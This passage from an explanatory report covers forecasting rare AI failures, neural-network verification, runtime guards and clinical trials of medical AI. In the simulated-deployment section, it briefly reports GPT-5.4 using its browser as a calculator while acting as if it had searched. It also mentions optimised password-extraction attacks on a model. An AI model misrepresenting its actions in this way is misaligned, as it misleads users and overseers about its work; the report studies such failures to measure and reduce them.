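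Schwarzer and Niekum distinguish three sources of error. Chance variation in the top scores affects every model and usually makes the forecast too high. Curvature in the tail can make it too high or too low. The most dangerous error arises when the test set lacks a rare kind of prompt. In their main experiment, a model had to keep a password secret, and 0.32% of the prompts were optimised attacks. A test set of 44 prompts had an 87% chance of containing no attacks, while a deployment set of 891 had a 94% chance of containing at least one. When the test set contains no attacks, a line fitted to its scores gives no information about them, however well it fits.

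Their remedy is to retrain the model so that its tail is easier to forecast. This cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60 in the password experiment, and a gentler version cut it by a factor of 3.2 on the toxic prompts. They trained only models of up to 8 billion parameters. An accurate forecast also doesn't prove that a model is safe. In a version without safeguards, the error fell sharply while the highest chance of leaking the password rose from about 11% to over 50%.

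*Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) instead extrapolates from altered versions of a model that fail more often. Its main example is a model fine-tuned to write code that always takes the same time to compare secret tokens. Occasionally the model writes an ordinary comparison, whose running time can leak information, but this is so rare that 2,000 attempts typically show no failures. The method partly reverses the effect of the fine-tuning until failures become common, measures their rate, and extends a straight line in the logarithm of the rate back to the original model. The estimate depends on the line staying straight where failures are too rare to measure without many more attempts.

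### When the tail changes

Extrapolation from past extremes fails if a new mechanism causes the failures. Decades of blackout records describe grids without learned controllers, so they contain no blackouts caused by one. Checking that new data look like old data gives little protection. Schwarzer and Niekum prove that two sets of inputs can be almost identical by standard statistical measures and still differ by any amount in their worst cases, because a type of input that occurs twice in a million barely affects those measures.

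A model update can also change the tail. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) tested how well they could predict a new model's failures without a tail formula. They replayed real conversations from an earlier model and had the new one write the next reply. Predicted and actual rates generally agreed within a factor of two to five. But GPT-5.4 sometimes used its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched. The replay predicted 1.7 such cases per 100,000, and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times the prediction. The researchers attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the replay and the live product.

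Overall, the predictions for GPT-5.4 were no better than assuming that each failure rate would stay the same as for the previous model, though they were better for most of the rates that changed substantially. These failures were all common enough to count. Forecasting a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations would mean accounting for the same changes between models and also extrapolating beyond the data.

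Users who adapt cause a different problem, because the forecast treats queries as random draws from a fixed mix. Suppose one query in 100 million uses a trick that causes a failure a tenth of the time. The trick then adds one failure per billion queries. If someone posts it online and its share rises to one query in 10,000, it adds one failure per 100,000 queries, 10,000 times as many, although the model has not changed. For this reason, He and colleagues distinguish conditions that don't depend on the system, such as the weather, from those that respond to it, such as people trying to defeat its protections. They suggest evaluating the second kind at its reasonable worst case.

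A developer can allow for a limited change in use. A result by Schwarzer and Niekum implies that if dangerous inputs will be at most ten times as frequent as in the test set, forecasting for ten times the planned number of queries accounts for the change, though not for chance error in the forecast. A hospital might be able to use past admissions to justify such a limit for next winter's patients, but a limit would be much harder to justify for people who share prompts that work.

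## Mathematical proof and hard limits on what the AI can do

Neural-network verification proves a limit on a network's output, called a certified bound, that holds for every input in a stated range, however rare. Unlike a forecast based on sampled inputs, the bound remains valid when the mix of inputs within that range changes, for example because users share a prompt that triggers a failure. Engineers can also limit harm without analysing the network by adding a runtime guard, a simple, separate mechanism that blocks or replaces any output that breaks a fixed limit.

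### Bounding a small network by hand

Take a network that controls a battery on a power grid. Its input x is the amount by which demand exceeds the forecast, in hundreds of megawatts, and can be anything from −1 to 1. The network has two neurons of a common type called ReLU, which pass on a positive number unchanged and turn a negative one into zero:

h₁ = max(0, x)

h₂ = max(0, x − 0.5)

The output is the power the battery supplies:

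y = h₁ − 2h₂

The battery can safely supply 60 megawatts, so the engineers want to prove that y never exceeds 0.6.

The simplest method calculates the range of each neuron's output from the range of its inputs. If x is between −1 and 1, then h₁ is between 0 and 1. The second neuron receives something between −1.5 and 0.5, so h₂ is between 0 and 0.5. The output would be largest if h₁ were 1 and h₂ were 0, which gives a bound of 1, or 100 megawatts. This bound is valid but too loose to prove the claim, because those two values never occur together. h₁ is 1 only when x is 1, and h₂ is then 0.5.

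A better method keeps track of x by replacing each neuron with a straight line. Over this range, h₁ is never above (x + 1)/2 and h₂ is never below (x − 0.5)/4. Substituting these lines gives

y ≤ (x + 1)/2 − (x − 0.5)/2 = 0.75

The bound has fallen to 75 megawatts, which is still too high. The engineers can split the range of x at zero and treat each half separately, a step called branching. When x is negative, both neurons output zero and so does the network. When x is positive, h₁ is exactly x, and (x − 0.5)/2 is a valid lower line for h₂, so y is at most x − (x − 0.5), or 0.5. The battery therefore never supplies more than 50 megawatts, which proves the claim. It supplies exactly 50 when x is 0.5, so the bound cannot be reduced further.

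### Exact search and faster methods

Verification tools can also find the exact maximum with mixed-integer programming, a kind of optimisation in which some variables must be whole numbers. Each neuron gets a variable b that is either 0 or 1. If the neuron's input z is between a negative number l and a positive number u, four inequalities describe it exactly:

h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ u × b, h ≤ z − l × (1 − b)

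Setting b to 0 forces h to be 0, and setting it to 1 forces h to equal z. The solver then searches for the input and the values of b that make the output largest. The battery network has only four combinations of b, but a network with 300 neurons has about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Solvers can rule out most combinations without trying them, but the solving time can still grow exponentially with the number of neurons.

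The fastest tools instead combine straight-line bounds with branching and run on graphics processors. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that tools of this kind again did best in the field's annual contest. One of the contest's benchmarks uses 45 networks, each with 300 neurons, that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. When researchers first checked these networks, some proofs took days and others never finished. The contest now allows 116 seconds per proof.

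Proofs about image classifiers still take a lot of computing time, even when the classifiers are trained to be easy to verify. Ladner and colleagues describe 60,000 attempts to determine whether small changes to an image's pixels could make such a classifier wrong. About 5% were unresolved after 1,000 seconds each. One classifier, built for changes of up to 2/255 of the brightness range, was right on 84% of unaltered photographs and provably right on 66% under every allowed change. Another, built for changes four times as large, was right on 57% and provably right on 35%. An AI scan reader that lost this much accuracy would probably make far more errors than the proof ruled out.

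### Certified bounds for power grids

Grid operators must find the cheapest generator outputs that meet demand without breaking limits on voltages, lines and generators. This is the AC optimal power flow problem, and solving it exactly is slow. In *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow*, Giraud, Nellikkath and colleagues (2025) trained neural networks to imitate the solutions on test grids with 57, 118, 300 and 793 buses (the points where lines, generators and customers connect). For each grid, they generated 55,000 scenarios with loads between 60% and 100% of nominal and kept 5,000 for testing.

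Giraud and colleagues compared two designs. A "power network" sets the generators and leaves a conventional solver to calculate the rest of the grid's state, which was 40 to 140 times faster than solving the original problem. A "voltage network" predicts the voltage at every bus, and a formula then gives the power flows. This was about 7,000 to 60,000 times faster than solving the original problem. Verification tools can't follow the power network's results through the conventional solver, so the researchers could certify only its generator outputs and generator voltages, but they could certify every type of limit for the voltage network.

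They trained each design twice, once in the usual way and once with an added penalty on the certified bound. The penalty applied to voltages and currents after 50 rounds of training, and also to generators after 300. To keep the penalty quick to calculate, they replaced the power equations with simpler bounds. For example, a current with components of 3 and 4 has a true size of 5, and their formula gives an upper bound of about 5.24.

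A verification tool can only check whether a violation can exceed a given size, so Giraud and colleagues narrowed the worst case by repeated halving. If the tool proved that no violation exceeded 8 units, they would next try 4. They treated a timeout as a failure to prove the smaller limit, which keeps the final bound valid but can leave it much too high. The time limit was 100 seconds for the two smaller grids and 300 seconds for the larger ones.

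The table shows how far the voltage network could break a generator's limit on active power, the power that does useful work. One unit is usually 100 megawatts.

| Grid | Usual training: worst in 5,000 samples | Usual training: certified bound | Trained against the bound: worst in 5,000 samples | Trained against the bound: certified bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 57 buses | 0.10 | 68.89 | 0.30 | 0.73 |
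| 118 buses | 1.21 | 70.98 | 1.48 | 2.32 |
| 300 buses | 3.80 | 171.85 | 3.70 | 17.20 |
| 793 buses | 0.75 | 3,820 | 0.76 | 4.66 |

After the usual training, the bound for the largest grid was 382,000 megawatts, about 29 times the grid's nominal load and too loose to be of any use to an operator. Training the model to lower the bound cut it by a factor of about 800, to 466 megawatts.

The true worst case lies somewhere between the worst sampled violation and the certified bound. On the 57-bus grid, that range was 0.10 to 68.89 units after the usual training and 0.30 to 0.73 after training against the bound. The new training made the range much narrower, but the worst sampled violation tripled, and the true worst case may not have shrunk. The network therefore did not necessarily become 800 times safer.

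A certified bound on violations proves that a limit always holds only if the bound is zero. Giraud and colleagues reached a bound of zero for the voltage network's line flows on the 57-bus grid and, to two decimal places, for the power network's generator voltages on the 118-bus grid. In the other cases, their verification put a bound on how badly the network might break the limits. On the 793-bus grid, the bound on voltage violations fell from 53 times the nominal voltage to 0.35 times, which they say may still be too high for widespread use.

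The improvement was smaller for the power network. The paper reports a fall of at least 55% in the network's certified violations of generator limits, but its table shows a fall of only about 45% on the 57-bus and 300-bus grids, and of 81% and 89% on the other two.

Training against the bound had drawbacks. On the 793-bus grid, the voltage network took 42% longer to train, and the average match between predicted and actual active demand at each bus fell from 89.5% to 84.9%. The mismatch across the whole grid was 1.3%, above the 1% that Giraud and colleagues consider acceptable. The penalty also targeted the average violation rather than the largest. On the 118-bus grid, over 70% of the generator limits had certified violations below 0.5% of the generator's capacity, but one had a certified violation of nearly 11%.

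A gap between samples and a certified bound can come from a loose bound or from bad inputs that the samples missed. *Maximal Load Shedding Verification for Neural Network Models of AC Line Switching* (Chevalier, Starkenburg and colleagues, 2025) shows that missed inputs can be important. The paper studies neural networks that select which power lines to switch off when wildfire risk is high, and uses optimisation to search for conditions in which those choices would cut off the most demand. In all 12 combinations of grid and network, the search found a worse case than 100 random samples did, with 1.1 to 3.6 times as much demand cut off. It never took much more than 30 seconds. However, a hundred samples is an easy benchmark to beat. The search may also have missed still worse cases, so its result is a lower limit on the worst case. An operator would want both this lower limit and a certified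 upper one.

### What a proof leaves open

The grid study's proofs cover loads only up to 100% of nominal, so they guarantee nothing if a record cold spell pushes demand to 105%. A wider input range would cover the cold spell but usually gives a looser bound. When Giraud and colleagues narrowed the range, nearly all the power network's certified violations fell close to zero. The voltage network's violations stayed large even for very small ranges, which they attribute to the complicated equations that link voltages to power flows.

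The only inputs to these networks are loads, and the grid layout is fixed, so when a line fails, the equations in the proof no longer describe the grid. Planners working to the N-1 rule need guarantees for such failures. A grid with 200 lines can lose one line in 200 ways and two in 19,900. At 300 seconds per bound, checking a single limit for every pair would take 69 days on one machine.

Sirman, Conway and colleagues (2026) proved in *Vancomycert* that a neural network dosing the antibiotic vancomycin never takes the drug's concentration in the blood above a safe limit, no matter how long treatment lasts. The proof requires each dose to add no more at its peak than the gap between the current concentration and the limit. Because what remains of earlier doses only declines, a concentration that starts below the limit stays below it after every dose. A verification tool checks that the network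 meets this requirement for each dose, and a proof assistant, a program that checks mathematical arguments, extends the result to any number of doses.

If the limit is 40 milligrams per litre and the current level is 25, a dose may add at most 15. But if the drug spreads through a volume 30% smaller than the model assumes, a dose calculated to add 15 will add about 21 and raise the level to 46. Sirman and colleagues treat the body as a single well-mixed compartment and acknowledge that more accurate models exist. They also model an oral drug, whereas hospitals normally give vancomycin intravenously for serious infections outside the gut.

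A proof that a network never gives too much vancomycin would also hold for a network that never gave any, and the patient could die of the infection. Showing that the dose is also high enough would require proving a second property, and for some patients no dose may satisfy both.

The right property to prove is even harder to state for language. One benchmark in the verification contest concerns harmful advice from medical chatbots. A separate model turns each sentence into 30 numbers, and a small network classifies the sentence from those numbers. The proof covers the small network for any numbers inside a box drawn around paraphrases that the developers generated. A patient's own wording may fall outside the box, and the proof does not cover the model that produces the numbers.

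A proof about a network's equations may not hold for the program that runs it. Computers round numbers, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of the steps and the precision used. In single precision, for example, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ comes to 0 instead of 1. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, showed that someone could deliberately build a network that is safe in theory but behaves differently on particular hardware or software. None of the verifiers they tested could be relied on to catch this. Accidental rounding errors are usually much smaller, so a margin between the certified bound and the safety limit gives some protection against them.

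Verification tools also contain bugs. In the 2026 contest, 8 of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked the required evidence. The winner gave one such answer, and a new, unfinished tool gave 955. The organisers usually don't know the right answer in advance, so they discover a false claim of safety only if another tool finds a counterexample, and the true number of false claims could be higher.

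He and colleagues consider proofs covering every scenario impractical for machines such as self-driving cars, because computing time grows rapidly and the bounds quickly loosen as the model gets larger and its surroundings more varied. They would rather prove that the probability of failure is below a set threshold. This is more achievable, but it again depends on knowing how often each situation occurs.

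### Guards that act while the system runs

The simplest runtime guard replaces any output outside a fixed range with the nearest permitted value:

action = min(upper limit, max(lower limit, AI output))

When a guard restricts an action to a fixed range, nobody has to analyse the neural network to prove that the action stays within it. For this reason, Giraud and colleagues are less worried about generator settings, which operators can restrict directly, than about voltages and line flows, which they can't. But an action within its own limits can still cause problems elsewhere. If the neural network assigns 500 megawatts to a generator that can supply only 400, the guard cuts the assignment to 400, and other generators have to supply the missing 100.

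### Dose limits and suspension in insulin pumps

An automated insulin system reads a glucose sensor every few minutes, calculates how much insulin the patient needs and instructs a pump to deliver it. A guard can check each instruction in three steps:

1. If the requested rate is above a maximum, the pump delivers the maximum.
2. If the insulin still active from recent doses has reached a ceiling, the pump delivers no extra dose.
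3. If glucose is low, or is falling fast enough to become low soon, the pump suspends delivery.

*Glycemic Safety Tube* (2026) simulates a controller whose pump can deliver at most 0.144 units of insulin a minute. Over three days and ten meals, the simulated patient's glucose stayed within the target range of 70 to 180 milligrams per decilitre and peaked at about 167. But a pump stuck at its maximum rate would deliver 69 units in an eight-hour night, more than many adults with type 1 diabetes use in a whole day. The rate limit prevents a single large dose but not a moderate error that lasts for hours, so the guard also needs a ceiling on active insulin.

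Suspending delivery cannot remove insulin the patient has already received, which keeps working for hours. Suspension also relies on the same glucose sensor as the controller. If the sensor reads too high, a common-cause failure occurs in which the controller gives too much insulin and the guard does not suspend delivery. The rate limit and the ceiling still work, because neither uses the glucose reading.

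False low glucose readings, which can occur when a patient lies on the sensor during sleep, can suspend insulin delivery needlessly. A sensor that takes a reading every five minutes produces 288 a day, so if one in 1,000 triggers a needless suspension, the patient has about two a week. A few minutes without insulin do little harm, but many hours can lead to ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. Requiring three low readings in a row would prevent many false suspensions, but the system would react ten minutes later to a real low.

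### Protective relays on the grid

A protective relay measures current and voltage on a power line. If the measurements indicate a short circuit, the relay signals a circuit breaker to disconnect the line, either at once or after a set delay. Relays near the fault act first, and more distant ones act only if those fail. Relays work the same way whether a person or a neural network chose the generator settings, so they limit the damage that a bad setting can do to equipment.

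One common type, the distance relay, divides voltage by current. A short circuit lowers the voltage and raises the current, so the ratio drops. Take a relay that trips when the ratio falls below half its normal value. In an emergency, a healthy line might have a voltage 15% below normal and a current 80% above it. The ratio is then

0.85/1.8 ≈ 0.47

The relay disconnects the line even though the line has no fault. Its power then shifts to neighbouring lines and lowers their ratios too, so relays that protect individual lines can help a cascade spread. An AI controller that saves money by running lines closer to their limits would make such trips more likely, even if it never broke a limit.

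Engineers can install several relays and choose how many must agree. Suppose that each relay has a one in 1,000 chance of missing a real fault and a one in 1,000 chance of tripping wrongly during a disturbance. If their errors are independent, the chances for the group are:

| Rule for opening the breaker | Misses a real fault | Trips wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| Either of two relays | 1 in a million | 2 in 1,000 |
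| Both of two relays | 2 in 1,000 | 1 in a million |
| Any two of three relays | 3 in a million | 3 in a million |

Requiring two of three keeps both kinds of error rare, while each of the other rules lets one kind become far more common. But the two-of-three rule does not help if an engineer enters the same wrong setting in all three. The heavily loaded line would also trip all three, because all would measure the same low ratio.

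### Pre-trade limits and kill functions

A trading firm can pass every order through a separate program before it reaches the exchange. The program rejects orders that are too large, are priced too far from the last trade, arrive too quickly, or would take the firm's total position or use of credit over a limit. If the rejections or losses pass a set level, a kill function cancels the firm's outstanding orders and blocks new ones. Staff can also trigger it by hand.

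A trading firm needs several limits because each one misses some errors. A faulty trading program might send 40 buy orders a second, each worth $10,000. None would break a $100,000 limit on order size, but in a minute the firm would have bought $24 million of shares. A $5 million limit on its total position would stop the program after 500 orders, or 12.5 seconds. But if the program alternately bought at a high price and sold at a low one, the firm's position would stay close to zero while its losses grew. Only a limit on losses or on the number of orders would stop that. The limits must also act quickly, because losses can grow as fast as they did at Knight Capital, which lost more than $400 million in under an hour in 2012.

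Stopping can also be costly, because a kill function cancels orders but leaves the firm with whatever it already owns. A firm might buy $50 million of shares and plan to sell $50 million of futures (contracts to trade at a later date) to protect itself against a market fall. If the kill function acts between the two trades, a 2% fall costs the firm $1 million. The firm could let staff place orders that reduce its risk while the program remains blocked, but that exception would need its own limits.

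During a sharp fall in prices, many firms' guards may also halt trading at the same time, leaving fewer buyers. This would make the fall worse even if each guard worked as intended. Firm-level limits cannot prevent this, which is one reason exchanges have market-wide circuit breakers.

### When a guard does more harm than good

A guard reduces expected harm only if

p × d × H > q × h

Here p is the chance of a dangerous output, d is the share of dangerous outputs that the guard stops, and H is the average harm a stopped output would have done. The chance that the guard intervenes wrongly is q, and the average harm when it does is h.

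An AI prescriber might order a dangerous dose once in a million orders. If its guard stops 99% of these orders but also blocks one correct order in 10,000, there are about 100 wrong blocks for every dangerous order. If the delay from each wrong block does a hundredth as much harm as an overdose, the wrong blocks together do about as much harm as one overdose. The guard prevents an average of only 0.99 overdoses per million orders, so the hospital would be slightly better off without it.

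The hospital could relax the limit, but the guard would then miss more overdoses. Reducing the harm of a wrong block is often easier. If a pharmacist reviews blocked orders within minutes, the average harm of a wrong block might fall to a thousandth of the harm of an overdose, and the guard would prevent about ten times as much harm as it caused. This benefit depends on the pharmacist still checking carefully when 99% of the blocked orders are correct.

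## What clinical trials can show about rare harm

A randomised trial can show whether patients fare better or worse when a hospital uses AI. Proofs and guards limit what the software can do, but they don't show this. Researchers randomly assign patients to care with or without the AI, so a difference in outcomes too large to be due to chance must come from the AI. Rare harm is difficult to detect this way because the trial must be very large. To detect a rise in serious harm from 1 to 2 per 10,000 patients, a trial needs about 235,000 patients in each arm.

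### The sum

For rare harms, the number of patients needed per arm is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (p₁ + p₂) / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ is the probability of harm without the AI and p₂ the probability with it. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the trial an 80% chance (its power) of detecting the rise if it is real. With 0.0001 and 0.0002,

n ≈ 7.85 × 0.0003 / 0.0001² ≈ 235,000

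At that size, researchers would expect about 24 harms in one arm and 47 in the other. Chance typically moves the gap between two such counts by about eight, so it is unlikely to produce a gap of 23. In a trial a tenth as large, they would expect about two harms in one arm and five in the other, and chance often produces a gap of that size.

| Harm without AI | Harm with AI | Patients per arm |
|---|---|---|
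| 1 in 100 | 2 in 100 | 2,300 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2 in 1,000 | 23,500 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 2 in 10,000 | 235,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1.5 in 10,000 | 785,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 2 in 100,000 | 2.4 million |

The rule of three requires far fewer cases, but it applies to failures that testers can recognise individually. Patients also die and deteriorate without AI, so a hospital usually needs a comparison group to tell whether the software makes these outcomes more common.

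Grid operators and exchanges can rarely run a trial. Texas has one main grid, and a controller that acts on half of it changes the power flows in the other half. A trading program's orders move prices for everyone, including the traders in any comparison group.

### Missed cancers that come to light

Missed cancers are rare in breast screening, but a large trial can still count them because the tumours keep growing and the women eventually see a doctor about their symptoms. Doctors call a breast cancer that appears between screening rounds an interval cancer. Sweden's MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) used interval cancers as its main outcome and counted those diagnosed up to two years after the last scheduled screening.

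Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, report the final result for 105,934 women randomly assigned to a control group or an AI group between April 2021 and December 2022. In the control group, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the AI group, software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas. Two radiologists read the mammograms that scored 10, and one read the rest. This cut the radiologists' reading workload by 44%, according to *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*. The trial measured how often the software and the radiologists missed a cancer together, so nobody had to assume that their errors were independent.

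The AI group had 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women and the control group had 1.76. That is about 82 and 93 women, based on the group sizes in The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*. The researchers had set a non-inferiority margin of 20%, so AI-supported reading would pass if the 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two rates stayed below 1.20. The ratio was 0.88, with an interval of 0.65 to 1.18.

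The result was a narrow pass, since by the usual approximation two more interval cancers in the AI group would have pushed the upper limit past 1.20. But screening found a larger share of cancers in the AI group (80.5%) than in the control group (73.8%), with the same rate of false alarms.

An upper limit of 1.18 still allows for about three extra interval cancers per 10,000 women. The trial also puts a looser limit on missed cancers than on interval cancers, because many interval cancers could not have been seen at screening. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025), radiologists re-examined the screening images of 119 Swiss women with interval cancers and found visible signs of cancer in only 31%. If the same share applied in Sweden, the control group had about 5.5 visible but missed cancers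 per 10,000 women, and the trial could not rule out a rise of more than half in that number. Tightening the margin from 20% to 5% would require about 14 times as many women, or 1.5 million.

### Language models in Kenyan clinics

Penda Health, a chain of clinics in and around Nairobi, is the source of the largest body of controlled evidence described here on language models in everyday care. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who have three years of training and a one-year internship. Penda's tool, AI Consult, uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to check a clinician's notes during the visit. A green mark means no concern, a yellow one offers advice, and a red one opens a warning that the clinician must acknowledge.

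Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, studied a rollout in which Penda gave AI Consult to a randomly chosen half of its clinicians. They report 39,849 visits in total, although their two groups add up to 39,579. Independent doctors rated a random sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. The paper's figures imply that diagnostic errors occurred in about 29% of visits with the tool and 35% without it, and treatment errors in about 49% and 57%.

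Errors this common are easy to compare, even though two doctors rating the same visit agreed only modestly on whether it contained one. Effects on patients were much harder to detect. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group. Confirming a difference that small would take about 24,000 answers per group, but Penda had fewer than 8,000.

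Staff filed 12 patient safety reports during the study, seven in the AI group and five in the other, including one death in each group. The reviewers found no case in which the tool's advice caused harm. In both fatal cases, the tool produced red alerts that might have helped. The clinician in the group without AI access could not see them, and the clinician in the AI group may have missed them because the display was unreliable in the first weeks. Problems are reported only if someone notices them and connects them to the visit, so these reports cannot establish how often harm occurred. OpenAI paid for the study, and several of its employees are co-authors.

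A later trial, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), measured patient outcomes. It randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without the tool, and enrolled 9,691 patients. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing emergency care or dying. It occurred in 102 patients (2.2%) in the AI group and 94 (2.0%) in the control group.

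After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds of treatment failure were 23% lower with the AI (95% interval from 45% lower to 8% higher). The adjustment reversed the direction of the difference, probably because the groups were unevenly spread across clinics. At one clinic, the AI group had 1,088 patients and the control group had 401. Neither the raw figures nor the adjusted ones show a clear effect.

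The researchers had planned for a much larger effect, a fall in treatment failure from 2% to 1%. They also needed a sample 50% larger because patients of the same clinician tend to have similar outcomes. The same adjustment would raise the 235,000 patients per arm in the opening example to about 353,000.

The trial was far too small to show whether the tool affected severe harm. It recorded 27 hospitalisations and six deaths, and independent reviewers attributed none of them to the tool. In the main analysis, 14 patients in the AI group and 17 in the control group died or went to hospital. The 95% interval for the adjusted odds ratio was 0.30 to 1.94, so the tool might have cut the odds of these events by 70% or nearly doubled them. At about six deaths per 10,000 patients, a trial would need some 57,000 patients per arm to detect a doubling in deaths, 12 times as many as this one had.

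The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* nevertheless describes the tool as safe, as does the trial's abstract. The trial paper's discussion section is the better guide, because Agweyu and colleagues warn there against reading the lack of a difference as proof of equal safety.

The trial's main outcome gave mild and severe events equal weight, so, like a simple count of blackouts, it could also fail to show a change in the tail. A tool that prevented ten return visits and caused five deaths would have improved the result.

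### Harmful advice that did no visible harm

Researchers can get more information from fewer patients by grading the advice itself. Most of the same team did this with an earlier version of AI Consult, which clinicians had to open themselves. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) had doctors review 1,469 visits from 2024. The doctors judged that 115 responses (7.8%) contained potentially harmful recommendations and that 37 of these responses (2.5% of the total) were a major concern. Clinicians fully or partly adopted 67 of the 115.

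At follow-up, none of these patients had come to harm as a result. That is reassuring about typical cases, but 67 patients are too few to reveal a harm that follows bad advice one time in 100. The harmful share is also uncertain. One reviewer raised ten of the 37 major concerns, and in most of the 37 the model had failed to correct a mistake already in the clinician's notes. The study had no comparison group, though the reviewers also counted 118 visits in which the tool had reduced a risk in the original notes.

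*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) compares two care plans from every visit at two Nigerian clinics. A health worker drafted a plan and could revise it after feedback from a language model. A doctor on site then saw the same patient and rated both versions without knowing which was which. Comparing two plans for the same patient removes the differences between patients, which are why ordinary trials need so many patients. But because the doctor also treated the patient, the study cannot show how often a bad plan would have led to serious injury.

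### Benchmarks that grade severity

A benchmark can include as many difficult cases as its designers like without putting anyone at risk. Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (*First, do NOHARM*, 2025) built such a benchmark from 100 written consultations in which a general doctor asks a specialist for advice, plus ten reworded versions of each. Three doctors rated every plausible action in a case, such as ordering a test or stopping a drug, by how much harm could result from taking or omitting it. An error counted as severe only if all three agreed.

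In one case, a woman with advanced melanoma had reacted dangerously to an infusion of a cancer drug and wanted to continue. The stronger of two sample answers was to cancel the next dose and refer her urgently to an allergy specialist. The weaker one was to go ahead with a slower infusion and drugs to dampen the reaction.

Across 20 language models and four medical search tools, the share of cases with potential for severe harm ranged from 2.9% to 24.6%, compared with 37% for doing nothing. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, such as a missing test or referral. Omissions are hard to prevent with the guards described earlier, because a dose ceiling, for example, can block a dangerous order but cannot add a missing one. A doctor may also overlook an omission when the answer is fluent. The true share of omissions may be lower, because the automatic grader often marked an action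 as missing when the answer implied it without stating it.

Wu and colleagues also ran a randomised study in which 101 doctors wrote plans for these cases. Access to GPT-5.4 improved the plans, but the doctors often left out good suggestions from the model, and their plans still scored below those of leading models working alone. Members of the public may gain even less. According to Reuters' *Oxford study shows AI no better than other methods* (2026), people who consulted AI in a randomised study made no better decisions than those who used other methods, such as an internet search (Bean, Payne and colleagues, *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, 2026).

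Doctors' ratings are expensive, so *No-Harm-Jury* (2026) proposes a jury of language models instead. In the Penda study, however, treatment errors fell by 21.5% according to GPT-4.1's ratings, but by only 12.7% according to the doctors' ratings. Korom and colleagues suggest that the tool may have trained clinicians to write notes that a language model rates highly. A jury of several models could have the same bias.

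### From benchmark cases to real patients

A severe-error rate of 10% on such a benchmark does not mean that one patient in ten is in danger, because the cases are not a representative sample of patient visits. Wu and colleagues searched 4,356 consultations at Stanford for detailed, clinically significant cases and kept ten from each of ten specialties. A rare kidney question therefore counts as much as a common skin complaint, and the benchmark leaves out ordinary visits in which no doctor would ask a specialist. Wu and colleagues warn that their rates are not real-world event rates.

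Suppose a model makes severe errors on 10% of difficult consultations and 0.1% of routine visits. If 2% of visits are difficult, the overall rate is

0.02 × 10% + 0.98 × 0.1% ≈ 0.3%

The same correction applies to tests made up of emergencies. In *ChatGPT Health fails to escalate half of medical emergencies, research finds*, Pye (2026) describes an evaluation in which OpenAI's consumer health tool failed to direct users to medical care in more than half of emergency cases. If one question in 1,000 concerned an emergency, there would be roughly one such failure per 2,000 questions, though each would still be serious for the person having the emergency.

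Reweighting cannot supply cases that the benchmark lacks, and its 1,100 tasks include reworded versions of the same cases. A model that fails on one version tends to fail on the others, so with the correlations that Wu and colleagues report (0.5 to 0.85), the tasks provide only about as much information as 116 to 183 independent cases. Even a model with no severe errors on any of the tasks could have a true severe-error rate of around 2% on cases of this kind.

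### Harms that trials leave open

Trials can set useful bounds on the rate of harms that affect at least a few patients in every thousand, if someone reliably records those harms and later patients resemble those in the trial. Only very large trials can do this for harms that affect around one patient in 10,000, and trials usually can't do it for rarer harms. The MASAI trial had unusually reliable records of harm.

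The second condition often fails for the patients at greatest risk. The Penda trial reasonably excluded people who needed immediate emergency treatment or referral, since they could not wait to give consent. But a missed warning sign is most dangerous in these patients, so the trial's death rate may poorly predict the death rate if clinicians used the tool for everyone.

Software also changes faster than trials finish. MASAI enrolled its first women in 2021 and published its main result in 2026. The trial tested version 1.7 of its software, and *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compares it with version 2.1. The newer version gave the highest score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, up from 87.1%, but did no better on interval cancers (44.5% and 45.0%). These figures suggest the update did no harm, but they come from old images and cannot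 show how radiologists would respond to the new scores.

Some failures hit every clinic at once, and enrolling more patients in a trial does little to reveal them. During the Penda trial, a configuration error briefly gave some clinicians in the control group access to the AI. The error affected 45 visits, and staff soon corrected it. A worse fault of the same kind, such as an update that switched off every red alert, might occur once in five years. A trial that enrolled patients for 86 days would have about a 5% chance of including that fault, whether it enrolled 10,000 patients or a million.

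## What failure reports from medical AI in use show

A product on sale soon reaches far more patients than any trial could enrol, so some of the rare failures that trials miss will occur in ordinary use. Regulators learn about these failures mainly from reports by manufacturers, hospitals and patients. They can use the reports to identify possible hazards but not to calculate a failure rate, because nobody knows how often people used the product or what share of its failures they reported.

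### How a failure reaches the regulator

In the United States, medical devices come under the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and the law treats much diagnostic software as a device. FDA's *Mandatory Reporting Requirements* lists who has to report a suspected failure:

| Who reports | What | To whom | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
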